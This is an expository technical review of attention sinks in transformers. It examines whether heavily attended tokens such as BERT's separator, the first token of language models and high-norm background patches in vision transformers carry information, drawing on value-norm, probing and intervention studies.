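# When heavily attended, low-content tokens carry real information in transformers

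## Attention weights, value vectors and what it means for a token to carry information

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and small square image patches in a vision model. Its central operation, attention, lets each token draw on the others and assigns a weight to every token it draws on. In trained transformers a few tokens, often a marker at the start of the text, a full stop or a patch of blank sky, receive far more of this weight than their meaning seems to warrant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named them attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement on a language model with 15 billion parameters, where the first token received 46.7 per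 cent of all attention on average across the layers and 83 per cent in one of them.

A common reading is that this attention does nothing, because the sink adds almost nothing to the output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, includes this view in its definition by treating low information content as part of what makes a token a sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) defines a sink by its attention alone, as a position that draws a disproportionate share from many tokens, and leaves the reason open. The attention-only definition is the useful one here, because asking whether sinks carry information would be circular if they were defined as tokens that carry none.

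### How an attention head produces its output

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and its basic parts have changed little since. The model holds a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention step and then a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each token separately, so information moves from one token to another only in the attention step.

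Both steps add their results to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. An attention step that outputs zero leaves the token's vector unchanged.

The attention step consists of several heads working in parallel, eight in the original model, and their outputs add up. Each head has its own learned matrices, with which it computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* determine how much weight *i* gives to *j*:

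Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The rest of the formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output for token *i* is then the sum of weight times value vector over all the tokens it can attend to:

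oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

One more matrix maps this result back to the width of the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that one can apply this matrix to each value vector before summing. The output is still a sum with one term per token, so we can ask how much any single token contributed.

Queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. The architecture allows a token to have a key that matches nearly every query and a value vector close to zero, or a key that matches almost no queries and a large value vector.

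Layer normalisation rescales a token's vector to a standard size, after each addition in the original design and before each step in many later models. In these later models, a head computes the value vector from the rescaled version, so a token with a very large residual stream need not have a large value vector. Rescaling also makes an update's effect depend on the size of the residual stream it is added to. Adding a vector of length 1 changes a stream of length 2 a great deal but hardly affects one of length 200.

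### Why softmax leaves no way to attend to nothing

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. A head's weights therefore cannot reflect that all the available tokens are poor matches. If 1,000 tokens match a query equally badly, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of their value vectors to the residual stream.

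A head that is useful only occasionally still has to attend to something the rest of the time. For example, the induction head described by Elhage and colleagues looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. When there is no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the start marker instead. Xiao and colleagues argue that sinks in general arise because the weights have to sum to one, so the surplus goes to some particular token.

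*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this intuition for one artificial task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must put nearly all its attention weight on the fixed first token at every non-trigger position. The proof is by contradiction. If some weight stayed on ordinary tokens, whose content varies freely, the value matrix would have to shrink them to almost nothing to keep the output at zero. The model then couldn't output their average when the trigger appeared. For models with several layers, the paper proves only that at least one layer must form a sink at some position.

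Replacing softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to one removes the need for a sink. Ran-Milo constructs such a model, which solves the task with no weight on the first token at non-trigger positions. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports no sinks in ordinary language models of up to a billion parameters when sigmoid attention without normalisation replaces softmax. A milder change is to add 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets the real tokens' weights sum to less than one. Xiao and colleagues note that this is equivalent to giving every head an extra token whose key and value are all zeros.

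These results are strong evidence that the sum-to-one rule produces sinks, but we can learn less from them about what a sink does once it exists. Ran-Milo's task requires an output of zero almost everywhere, so its sinks had to act as off switches. A trained model may use heavily attended tokens in other ways too.

### Causal and bidirectional attention

The information a token can carry depends on which tokens it can attend to. In a causal model, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this in the half of their model that writes the translation by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Most language models that generate text are causal. In a bidirectional model, every token can attend to every other. Examples include BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words,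 and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token.

The first token in a causal model can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends on that token alone. If every input opens with the same start marker, the marker's value vector in a given head is always the same and cannot carry information about the text that follows. Only the attention weight that later tokens give it can change. If the text opens with an ordinary word instead, the value vector may reflect that word, but nothing after it. This second case is common. Xiao and colleagues report that Llama-2's developers added start markers before cutting the training text into chunks, so the token in first position was mostly random.

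Unlike the first token, a full stop halfway through a paragraph can have gathered information from everything before it. In a bidirectional model, any token, even a patch of blank sky, can have gathered information from the whole input. We can therefore infer little about sinks in vision transformers from evidence about the first token of a language model.

The causal mask also helps explain where sinks form. Xiao and colleagues argue that the earliest tokens are the easiest to train as sinks because almost every later token can attend to them. No position has this advantage under bidirectional attention, where Su and colleagues report that sinks form on low-information background patches and on structural markers such as [CLS], an extra token whose final state serves as a summary of the input.

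### One attention map, two computations

The size of each token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times the norm (length) of its value vector. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and their value vectors have norms of 0.1, 5 and 5. The contributions then have lengths of 0.08, 0.75 and 0.25, so the first token gets 80% of the attention but contributes the least. Kobayashi and colleagues use a similar case, with a large weight on a nearly zero vector, to show how attention weights alone can mislead.

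If the first norm rises to 5 and everything else stays the same, the first token's contribution becomes 4.0 and dominates the output, even though the attention map hasn't changed.

| Token | Weight | Contribution, first norm 0.1 | Contribution, first norm 5 | Contribution with the first token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.08 | 4.00 | none |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
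| Third | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

These are lengths, and the vectors may partly cancel when the head sums them, so the output's length is at most 1.08 in the first case and 5.0 in the second.

The last column shows what happens if the head cannot attend to the first token. Softmax then divides all the weight between the remaining two, which get 0.75 and 0.25, and their contributions grow fivefold. So even when the sink adds almost nothing, its presence reduces the other tokens' contributions to a fifth of what they would be without it.

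### Four claims about a sink

Here vₛ is the sink's value vector, and Aᵢₛ is the attention weight from token *i* to the sink. When people say that a sink "does nothing" or "matters", they may mean any of four things.

1. The sink is a no-op. Tokens that attend to it receive an update close to zero, because vₛ is close to zero.
2. It makes a constant contribution. The vector vₛ is not negligible, but it is nearly the same for every input, like the fixed bias term in an ordinary neural network layer. Su and colleagues review evidence for this under the name of implicit attention bias.
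3. It supplies input-specific content. The vector vₛ differs between inputs, and from it one can recover something about the input: what the picture shows, say, or what the preceding sentence was about.
4. It has an effect through withheld attention. Weight on the sink is weight that other tokens do not get, so less of their content enters the output.

Only the third is a claim that the sink carries information in the strict sense. A constant contribution carries no information about the input, but the network may still need it, since a network trained with a bias term can fail badly without that term.

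Within a single head and for a single input, a no-op rules out both a constant contribution and input-specific content, because both require a value vector of non-negligible size. Constant and input-specific contributions exclude each other only in their pure forms. Any vₛ can be split into its average over many inputs and its deviation from that average, and a real sink may have a large average and a small but readable deviation. Withheld attention is compatible with all three. Because the weights sum to one, every sink withholds some attention from other tokens, and the open question is whether the model would perform worse without this effect. In a no-op sink, this is the only effect, because the sink adds nothing to the head's output.

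The term "broadcast" does not correspond to any single item on this list. Fesser and colleagues use it for a sink from which many tokens receive the same non-negligible update. An update shared by all tokens of one image may still differ between images, so a broadcast can be constant or input-specific.

These claims concern a head and a token together, because each head has its own value matrix. A patch may hold a description of the whole image in its residual stream, which one head's value matrix maps to nearly zero and another head passes on. A token can therefore add almost nothing through one head and still store facts about the image. Some apparent disagreements in the literature are between compatible claims of this kind.

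### What norms, probes and interventions can show

A tiny value norm on a heavily attended token is good evidence for a no-op in that head, and the measurements that support the no-op reading are mostly of this kind. A large norm rules out a no-op, but it doesn't show whether the token carries information about the input, because a vector that is the same for every input can be just as long as one that varies. Studies also differ in whether they measure the value vector before or after the output matrix, which can change its length.

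A linear probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as the class of an image, from one token's vector. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the vector contains that property in an accessible form, but the transformer may not use it. Most probes also read the token's full vector, so their success doesn't show whether a given attention head passes the information on.

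To measure whether a model uses information, researchers change something inside the model and record what happens to its output. The claim being tested depends on the change. Setting vₛ to zero removes its contribution, whether that is a constant or a message, and leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged. Replacing vₛ with its average over many inputs keeps the constant and removes the message, so damage from this replacement points to input-specific content. Blocking attention to the sink removes vₛ and also redistributes the sink's weight to the other tokens. In the example above, zeroing the first value vector leaves the other contributions at 0.75 and 0.25, while blocking the token raises them to 3.75 and 1.25. If a model still works after zeroing but fails after blocking, it probably depends on the sink keeping attention weight away from the other tokens.

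Interventions can overstate or understate how much information a token carries. Zeroing a vector may put the model in a state that never occurred in training, and the damage may come more from that unfamiliar state than from any lost content. If a deletion does no harm, the token may still carry information that another head also supplies.

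## Value-norm measurements that support the no-op reading

The no-op reading comes from *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), published four years before Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks. Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens through BERT and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP], the marker that follows each passage of text in BERT's input. [SEP] occurs twice in each segment, so an even spread would have given it about 1/64 of the attention.

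### The separator token in BERT

Clark and colleagues doubted that other tokens attend to [SEP] to read a summary of its segment. To build that summary, [SEP] would have to attend broadly to the text, but more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP].

Clark and colleagues also noticed that heads with a recognisable function attend to [SEP] when that function doesn't apply. In one head in layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the head picks out the right verb 86.8% of the time. Words that aren't nouns, to which this function doesn't apply, mostly attend to [SEP] in the same head. Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to [SEP] is a no-op.

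To test this, Clark and colleagues computed how fast BERT's training loss changes when a single attention weight changes slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, these gradients are very small for the weights on [SEP]. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] makes little difference to BERT's output.

The formula for a head's output shows what the test measures. Since oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, the gradient for one weight is

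∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ

where L is the loss and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at token *i*. This product is small if the value vector of [SEP] is short. It is also small if that vector is at right angles to gᵢ, or if the loss barely depends on this head at all. And the test varies one weight while holding the others fixed, which softmax doesn't allow. The small gradients are therefore evidence that [SEP] adds little, but BERT may still need it to keep attention away from other tokens.

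### The length of what a token adds

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the contributions directly, on 992 sequences from the same Wikipedia data. For each pair of tokens they computed ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the value vector after the output matrix. [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas dominate the attention weights in many layers, but their contributions, measured by ‖αf(x)‖, are generally small.

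For [SEP], [CLS], full stops and commas, a larger attention weight α tends to come with a shorter value vector f(x), which offsets it. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation between α and ‖f(x)‖, which is −1 if tokens with larger weights always have shorter vectors and 0 if there is no relation. It was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. (An appendix describes these figures as correlations between α and the weighted length ‖αf(x)‖, probably by mistake, because ordinary tokens would then show a strong positive correlation.) The offsetting is strong for [SEP] but weak for punctuation, so many individual punctuation tokens could have both a large weight and a long vector.

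Sinks are not the only tokens with short vectors in BERT. The more common a word is, the shorter its f(x) tends to be. Across the vocabulary, frequency rank has a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of f(x), but only 0.06 with attention weight. So BERT seems to limit the influence of common, uninformative words mainly by giving them short vectors. The short vector of [SEP], the 28th most frequent item in a vocabulary of about 30,000, fits this pattern.

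Kobayashi and colleagues tested their measure, the length of each token's vector after scaling by its attention weight, on a translation model. They used attention to guess which German word each English word corresponds to, and compared the guesses with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they picked the word with the largest weight and 25.0% when they picked the word with the longest weighted vector. Part of the gain came from the end-of-sentence marker, which had large weights but short vectors. Weighted length thus seems to be a better guide than weight alone to what a model takes from its input.

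### Strong keys and small values in language models

The same mismatch appears in causal language models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* shows that in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from about the second layer on, the first token has a far longer residual-stream vector than other tokens but much shorter keys and values. The first token still attracts high attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. The attention score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them, and the large cosine more than makes up for the short key.

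This suggests that the model needs a key to match its queries, whether or not the corresponding value carries any content. The same researchers tested the idea by training small models, of about 60 million parameters, with an extra learnable key in every head and its value fixed at zero. They counted a head as having a sink if a position received more than 30% of its attention on average. In an unmodified model, 18.2% of heads had a sink on the first token. With the extra key, none did, and 73.3% of heads had a sink on the extra key. The loss on held-out text was 3.72 with the extra key and 3.73 without it.

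They then replaced the zero with fixed vectors of increasing length, all pointing along a single coordinate.

| Length of the extra value vector | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |

As the extra position adds more to the output, the models use it less as a sink and return to the first token, whose value they can still learn to shrink. I think this is the best evidence for the no-op reading in causal models, because it shows that a sink with no content is sufficient. It doesn't prove that the sinks in larger trained models are equally empty.

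Another experiment in the same paper also supports the no-op reading. Replacing the first token of every training chunk with a random one raised the share of heads with a sink on that token from 18.2% to 27.0%. A random token carries no useful information about the text that follows, so these sinks seem unlikely to be a source of information.

### Heads that are active only on some inputs

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) explain in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* how large attention weights and small values could develop together during training. They call a head dormant on a token if it adds almost nothing to that token's residual stream, and active if it adds a lot. The same head can be either, depending on the input.

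Researchers trained a one-layer model with a single attention head on artificial sequences of characters. Each sequence begins with a start marker. After most characters, the next one is drawn from fixed probabilities that depend only on the current character. After three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character repeats the one just before the trigger. The trained head attends to that preceding character when the current token is a trigger, and mostly to the start marker otherwise. The start marker has the shortest value vector.

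Removing parts of the model confirmed this division of labour. With the attention head zeroed, the model predicted ordinary characters as well as before, but its predictions after triggers were worse than random guessing. With the feed-forward network zeroed, its predictions of ordinary characters were nearly random, but it still copied far better than chance.

At ordinary characters, the feed-forward network already gives the right answer, so anything the head adds makes the prediction worse. As in Ran-Milo's task, the head can't shrink every value vector, because it needs most of them elsewhere. Training can reduce the damage by moving attention to the token whose value does the least harm. Once most of the attention goes there, that token's remaining value affects almost every prediction, so training shrinks it further, which makes the token an even better place for surplus attention.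 Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. In their experiment, both kinds of prediction were close to optimal after 1,000 training steps, but attention on the start marker kept rising and the marker's value norm kept falling long after that.

The argument holds only if the model can predict well without the head at many positions and the head needs the other tokens' values elsewhere. If a head contributes something useful at every position, the theory does not predict an empty sink.

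Some evidence suggests that real models behave this way. Guo and colleagues found that the sink's value norm also fell steadily during the training of OLMo, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, although their evidence on the predicted growth rate of the attention scores was inconclusive. They also identified a head in Llama 2 that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Zeroing a head's output on the kind of text where it is dormant leaves the loss on that text unchanged.

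A head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B is easier to interpret. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe it as an if-else rule. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply; if not, it attends to the start marker. In the example they plot, the apostrophe has the largest value norm and the start marker the smallest. The head therefore makes a substantial update after an apostrophe and changes the residual stream very little the rest of the time, which Barbero and colleagues call an approximate no-op. (Their broader argument is that such sinks limit how quickly token representations blend together.)

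This is a very clean example, but it covers only one head, in the first layer. Tokens there haven't yet received information from each other, so a value vector can reflect only the token itself and not its context. The example therefore doesn't show what sinks contain in later layers.

### How many heads models can do without

If dormant heads add nothing, zeroing many of them at once should do no harm. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, using 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They compared 12 ways of scoring how inactive a head is. Six basic scores measure the average attention on the first token, how concentrated the attention is, the norm of the first value vector, the average norm of all value vectors, the norm of the head's output at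 the last token, and the average norm of its output over all tokens. The other six divide each of these by its layer average.

For every new input, they computed the scores and zeroed the output of each head whose score was beyond a chosen threshold. On average, they could zero 12.2% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, within 1% of the original model's. This estimate is somewhat favourable because they picked the best score for each model using the same questions. The share ranged from about 6% to 21% between models. Two other benchmarks gave higher averages, with 21.4% for questions about everyday physics and 14.5% for working out what a pronoun refers to.

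A head's average output norm relative to its layer was the best single score for finding heads that could be zeroed without hurting accuracy. It ranked first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. Attention to the first token worked much less well. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected heads by that score, they could zero only 4.6% of heads on average before accuracy suffered. In one Llama 3 model, the heads selected by other scores hardly overlapped with those that attended most to the first token.

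These results partly support the no-op reading, since many heads have outputs so small that the model works without them on a given input. They also weaken it, because heavy attention to the first token does not reliably identify these heads, so one cannot infer from an attention map that a head is doing nothing. A head may attend to the first token at most positions and still do something important at a few, or its sink may add something the model needs. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

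The comparison is also not entirely fair to the first-token score. OLMo-2 models often use other tokens as sinks, and these models account for much of the gap between the two averages. In one of them, a head needed to put an average of only 7.7% of its attention on the first token to rank in the top 15% by this score on MMLU. Most of us wouldn't call that a sink, so we learn little about heads with sinks by zeroing heads like these.

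### Where a small norm can mislead

A short vector can matter because of its direction. If 30 heads each add a vector of length 0.1 in the same direction, the total has length 3. Heads can also cancel one another, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note, so the norm of one head's output doesn't determine its effect on the sum. This is less of a problem for their own experiment, because they zeroed the selected heads together and measured the model's accuracy.

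The mathematics of Guo and colleagues' artificial task gives a more precise example. In a simplified version of their model, where the value vector adds directly to the scores for the next character, the best value vector for the start marker is

β = c·**1** − e^(−α) r

Here c is any number, **1** is a vector of ones, α is now the attention score of the start marker before softmax, and r is the combined value of the other tokens. The first term raises every character's score by the same amount, so it has no effect on the predicted probabilities, however long it is. The second term shrinks towards zero as α grows, but it exactly cancels the small amount of content that leaks in from the other tokens. So a vector's length can overstate or understate its effect. The leak is small when α is large, so the sink is still close to a no-op in this case. Replacement tests are needed to tell whether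 direction matters for the first token of a full-sized language model.

Averages can also hide exceptions. The Llama 2 head that Guo and colleagues found would look useless in a study based only on Wikipedia. Kobayashi and colleagues' contributions for [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation are averages over all 12 heads in a layer and hundreds of texts, so a token could contribute a lot through one head without changing the average much. Nor does the 12.2% figure mean that one could permanently delete an eighth of a model's heads, because different heads may be inactive on the next input.

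A result for one kind of token can't be assumed to hold for another without further evidence. The separator in BERT looks empty partly because it attends almost entirely to separators, so this result is not evidence that a full stop is empty when it attends to the sentence before it, or that a background patch is empty when it attends to the rest of the image.

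## Probing and similarity tests of high-norm tokens in vision transformers

The token for a background patch in a vision transformer may describe the whole image instead of the patch's own few pixels. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) argued in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that this happens in several widely used models. They focused on DINOv2, a Meta image model that learns from unlabelled pictures. LOST, which finds objects by comparing patch vectors, worked well with DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, but poorly with DINOv2. Plots of [CLS] attention in DINOv2 showed isolated bright spots, often on plain background, and the tokens at those spots had unusually long output vectors.

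### High-norm patches in DINOv2

In the largest version of DINOv2, which has 40 layers, most patch tokens leave the last layer with a norm between 0 and 100. A small, clearly separate group has far larger norms. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand and called every token above it a high-norm token. These made up 2.37% of the tokens in their sample of images.

High-norm tokens begin to stand out around layer 15, and they appear only after about a third of training. Of the six sizes of DINOv2 that Darcet and colleagues compared, only the three largest had them. Size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, both have high-norm tokens at a size where DINOv2 has none. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce them.

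*Vision Transformers Need Registers* examines where high-norm tokens form by comparing each patch with its four neighbours just after the model turns pixels into vectors, before any attention. The patches that later become high-norm tokens are already very similar to their neighbours. Overwriting such a patch loses little information, because the patches around it contain almost the same content. High-norm tokens are also more common near image edges, where photographs tend to show background.

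Image content does not fully determine where high-norm tokens appear. In the released DINOv2, they fall in vertical stripes, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens are high-norm. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the way the training code resized the position information. The stripes disappeared when they trained models with a corrected resizing step.

### What linear probes can read from these tokens

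Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes to find out what high-norm tokens contain. Two of the probes tested for local information. The first predicted a patch's position in the image, which the model adds to every patch before the first layer. It was correct for 41.7% of normal patches but only 22.8% of high-norm ones, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 patches, respectively. The second reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for normal patches and 25.23 for high-norm ones.

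So later layers have removed much of the local information from high-norm tokens or made it hard to read. Some of it seems to remain, since 22.8% accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of positions. But high-norm tokens are more common at certain positions, and a probe can score higher by favouring those positions, so this score may overstate how much position information each token holds.

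In a third set of probes, Darcet and colleagues tested for global information. They picked one patch at random from each image, either normal or high-norm, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that patch's vector alone. They did the same with [CLS] and repeated the experiment on 14 datasets, seven of which are shown in the table. The last column gives the high-norm patch's gain over a normal patch as a share of [CLS]'s gain over a normal patch.

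| Dataset | Classes | Normal patch | High-norm patch | [CLS] | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | aircraft variants | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% | 88% |
| Cars | car models | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% | 92% |
| CUB | bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% | 91% |
| SUN | types of scene | 37.7% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ten broad categories | 97.1% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 96% |
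| Places205 | types of scene | 53.1% | 55.1% | 66.4% | 15% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 mixed categories | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% | 16% |

The Aircraft result strongly suggests that high-norm tokens carry information. One patch of sky or runway can't show which variant of an aircraft is in the picture, yet the probe identifies the variant from a single high-norm token 79.1% of the time. Picking different random patches changed both Aircraft scores by only about half a point. The comparison may understate the difference between high-norm and normal tokens, because high-norm tokens are mostly on background, while a randomly chosen normal patch sometimes shows part of the aircraft.

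Normal patches also contain global information. On CIFAR-10, a probe using a single normal patch reaches 97.1% accuracy. Every patch can take in information from the others over 40 layers of attention, so high-norm and normal tokens differ in how much global information they hold, not in whether they hold any.

The gain varies widely across datasets. On 12 of the 14, a high-norm token closes at least 88% of the gap between a normal patch and [CLS]. On ImageNet and Places205 it closes only about 15%, and on ImageNet it remains 17 points behind [CLS]. On SUN, which consists of scenes, as Places205 does, the high-norm token is level with [CLS]. This doesn't fit the explanation that high-norm tokens are good at fine distinctions between similar objects and poor at broad categories.

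Darcet and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. ImageNet and Places205 are by far the largest of the datasets, so it may come from how the probes were trained rather than from what information the tokens contain. A later replication, described below, found a much larger gain on ImageNet.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes support the claim that the models store global information there, but they cannot show that the models retrieve it.

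Masked autoencoders provide some indirect evidence about why a model would store global information in high-norm tokens. These models learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, and their feature maps have no high-norm spots. Darcet and colleagues suggest that this is because the training objective concerns only individual patches and doesn't require a summary of the whole image.

### Which findings hold in other models

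Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated these experiments on DINOv2 and extended them to other models. They divided the original work into five claims and checked each one. They counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as high-norm, rather than using a fixed cutoff. Under this definition, every model has some high-norm tokens, even if its norms are all similar.

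Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed the claim that bright spots in attention maps are high-norm tokens for the largest DINOv2, but not for DINOv2-L, the next size they examined. In DINOv2-L, some patches receive heavy attention from [CLS] although their output norms are ordinary. Findings about high-norm tokens therefore apply only to attention sinks that also have high norms.

The second claim, that large models develop high-norm tokens, held for the large versions of DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, but small models can have them too. The base version of OpenCLIP has larger norms than the much bigger "huge" version. Only the original DINO and the small and base versions of DINOv2 had clean feature maps. This corrects Darcet and colleagues less than it may seem to, since they had found the size threshold only within DINOv2 and had noticed that smaller OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models behave differently.

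The third claim is that high-norm patches tend to lie in areas with little information. In the largest DINOv2, they were about 2.5 times as likely as normal patches to do so. A medium-sized DeiT-III and OpenCLIP-B showed the same tendency. DINOv2-S showed the opposite, but its top 2% of tokens aren't really outliers.

Baxevanakis and colleagues tested the fourth claim, that high-norm tokens replace local information with global information, by training new probes for position, pixels and ImageNet class. The first four rows below are ordinary vision transformers. The last two, Swin and PVT, are hierarchical models, which either restrict attention to small windows or reduce the number of patches from stage to stage. Neither has a [CLS] token, so the average of all patches takes its place.

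| Model | Position accuracy, normal / high-norm | Pixel error, normal / high-norm | Class accuracy, normal / high-norm / [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.48% / 7.60% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% / 81.6% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.53% / 7.05% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% / 81.1% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76% / 8.19% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% / 75.8% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05% / 19.18% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% / 74.8% |
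| Swin-S | 19.44% / 13.38% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% / 82.0% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.84% / 100.00% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% / 80.9% |

The class scores support the original finding in all three ordinary models that have a distinct group of high-norm tokens. The gain over a normal patch is 18.3 points in DINOv2-G and about 10 in the other two. In DINOv2-S, which has no such group and so serves as a control, the gain is only 1.4 points.

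In the DINOv2-G row, the high-norm score on ImageNet is 68.3%, close to the original 69.0%, but the normal-patch score is 50.0% instead of 65.8%, so the gain is 18.3 points instead of 3.2. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained their probes on 200,000 of the dataset's more than 1.2 million images, choosing only images with at least one high-norm token. The size of the gain thus depends heavily on the images and the training procedure. High-norm tokens score below [CLS] in both experiments, which suggests that a single high-norm token holds a less complete or less accessible summary of an ImageNet picture than [CLS] does.

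The evidence that high-norm tokens lose local information is more mixed than Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest. They conclude that these tokens do worse on both local tasks in all four ordinary models. The pixel errors support this, but the position scores do so clearly only in the two DINOv2 models. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe predicts the exact position more often for high-norm tokens (8.19% against 6.76%), although its average error is larger. In DeiT3-M, it predicts the exact position less often for high-norm tokens but has a smaller average error, and both differences are small. In DINOv2-S, the top 2% of tokens have also lost some local information, but without a comparable gain in global information.

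The pattern does not hold in the hierarchical models. Swin's high-norm tokens are slightly better for predicting both pixels and class, while PVT's are worse for class and perfect for position. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the perfect score to PVT's convolutions, which mix neighbouring patches and preserve their layout. The score may have a simpler explanation, because PVT's final grid has only 49 patches and the top 2% is therefore about one patch per image. If that patch is always in the same place, a probe can predict its position without using any information in the token.

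The fifth claim concerns register tokens, which are extra tokens without image content that Darcet and colleagues add before training. These tokens take over the role of high-norm patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that DINOv2 models trained with registers have clean attention maps. They also tested whether registers contain anything that [CLS] lacks. Adding all four registers to a classifier that received [CLS] and the average patch barely changed its accuracy, which went from 85.07% to 84.92% in the base model and from 86.62% to 86.74% in the large one. So any global information registers hold seems to overlap with what [CLS] and the patches already provide.

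### The case that high-norm tokens are the same for every image

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. They compared the directions of high-norm tokens in the largest DINOv2 on 500 ImageNet pictures. Within an image, two high-norm tokens were on average only 3.1 degrees apart, while the average angle between any two patches was 72.8 degrees. When they averaged the high-norm tokens of each image, the averages for different images were 5.5 degrees apart. Since the direction hardly depends on the image, Wang and colleagues concluded that high-norm tokens contain essentially no information about the input, local or global.

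They explain the shared direction by the model's weights. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and when many matrices act on a vector in turn, the most strongly stretched direction can come to dominate. To apply this idea to a transformer, Wang and colleagues approximated each layer by a linear map. They assumed that the input has only one token, which makes every attention weight equal to 1 and leaves only the value and output matrices. They also ignored the rescaling in layer normalisation and replaced part of the feed-forward network with the best linear fit on 100,000 random inputs. Layer *i* then becomes

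x → Eᵢx + fᵢ

and the matrices up to that layer combine into the product Gᵢ = Eᵢ Eᵢ₋₁ ⋯ E₀. The singular value decomposition of this product writes its effect on any input x as

Gᵢx = σ₁(r₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(r₂·x)u₂ + …

Here the r's are input directions, the u's are the corresponding output directions, and the σ's are the factors by which the matrix stretches each input direction, in decreasing order. If σ₁ is much larger than the rest, the output points almost along u₁ for nearly any x. Wang and colleagues computed u₁ from the weights alone and found that, after layer 20, it lies very close to the direction of the actual high-norm tokens. As a further check, they capped the stretching factors of the model's linear layers, which reduced both the number of high-norm tokens and their norms.

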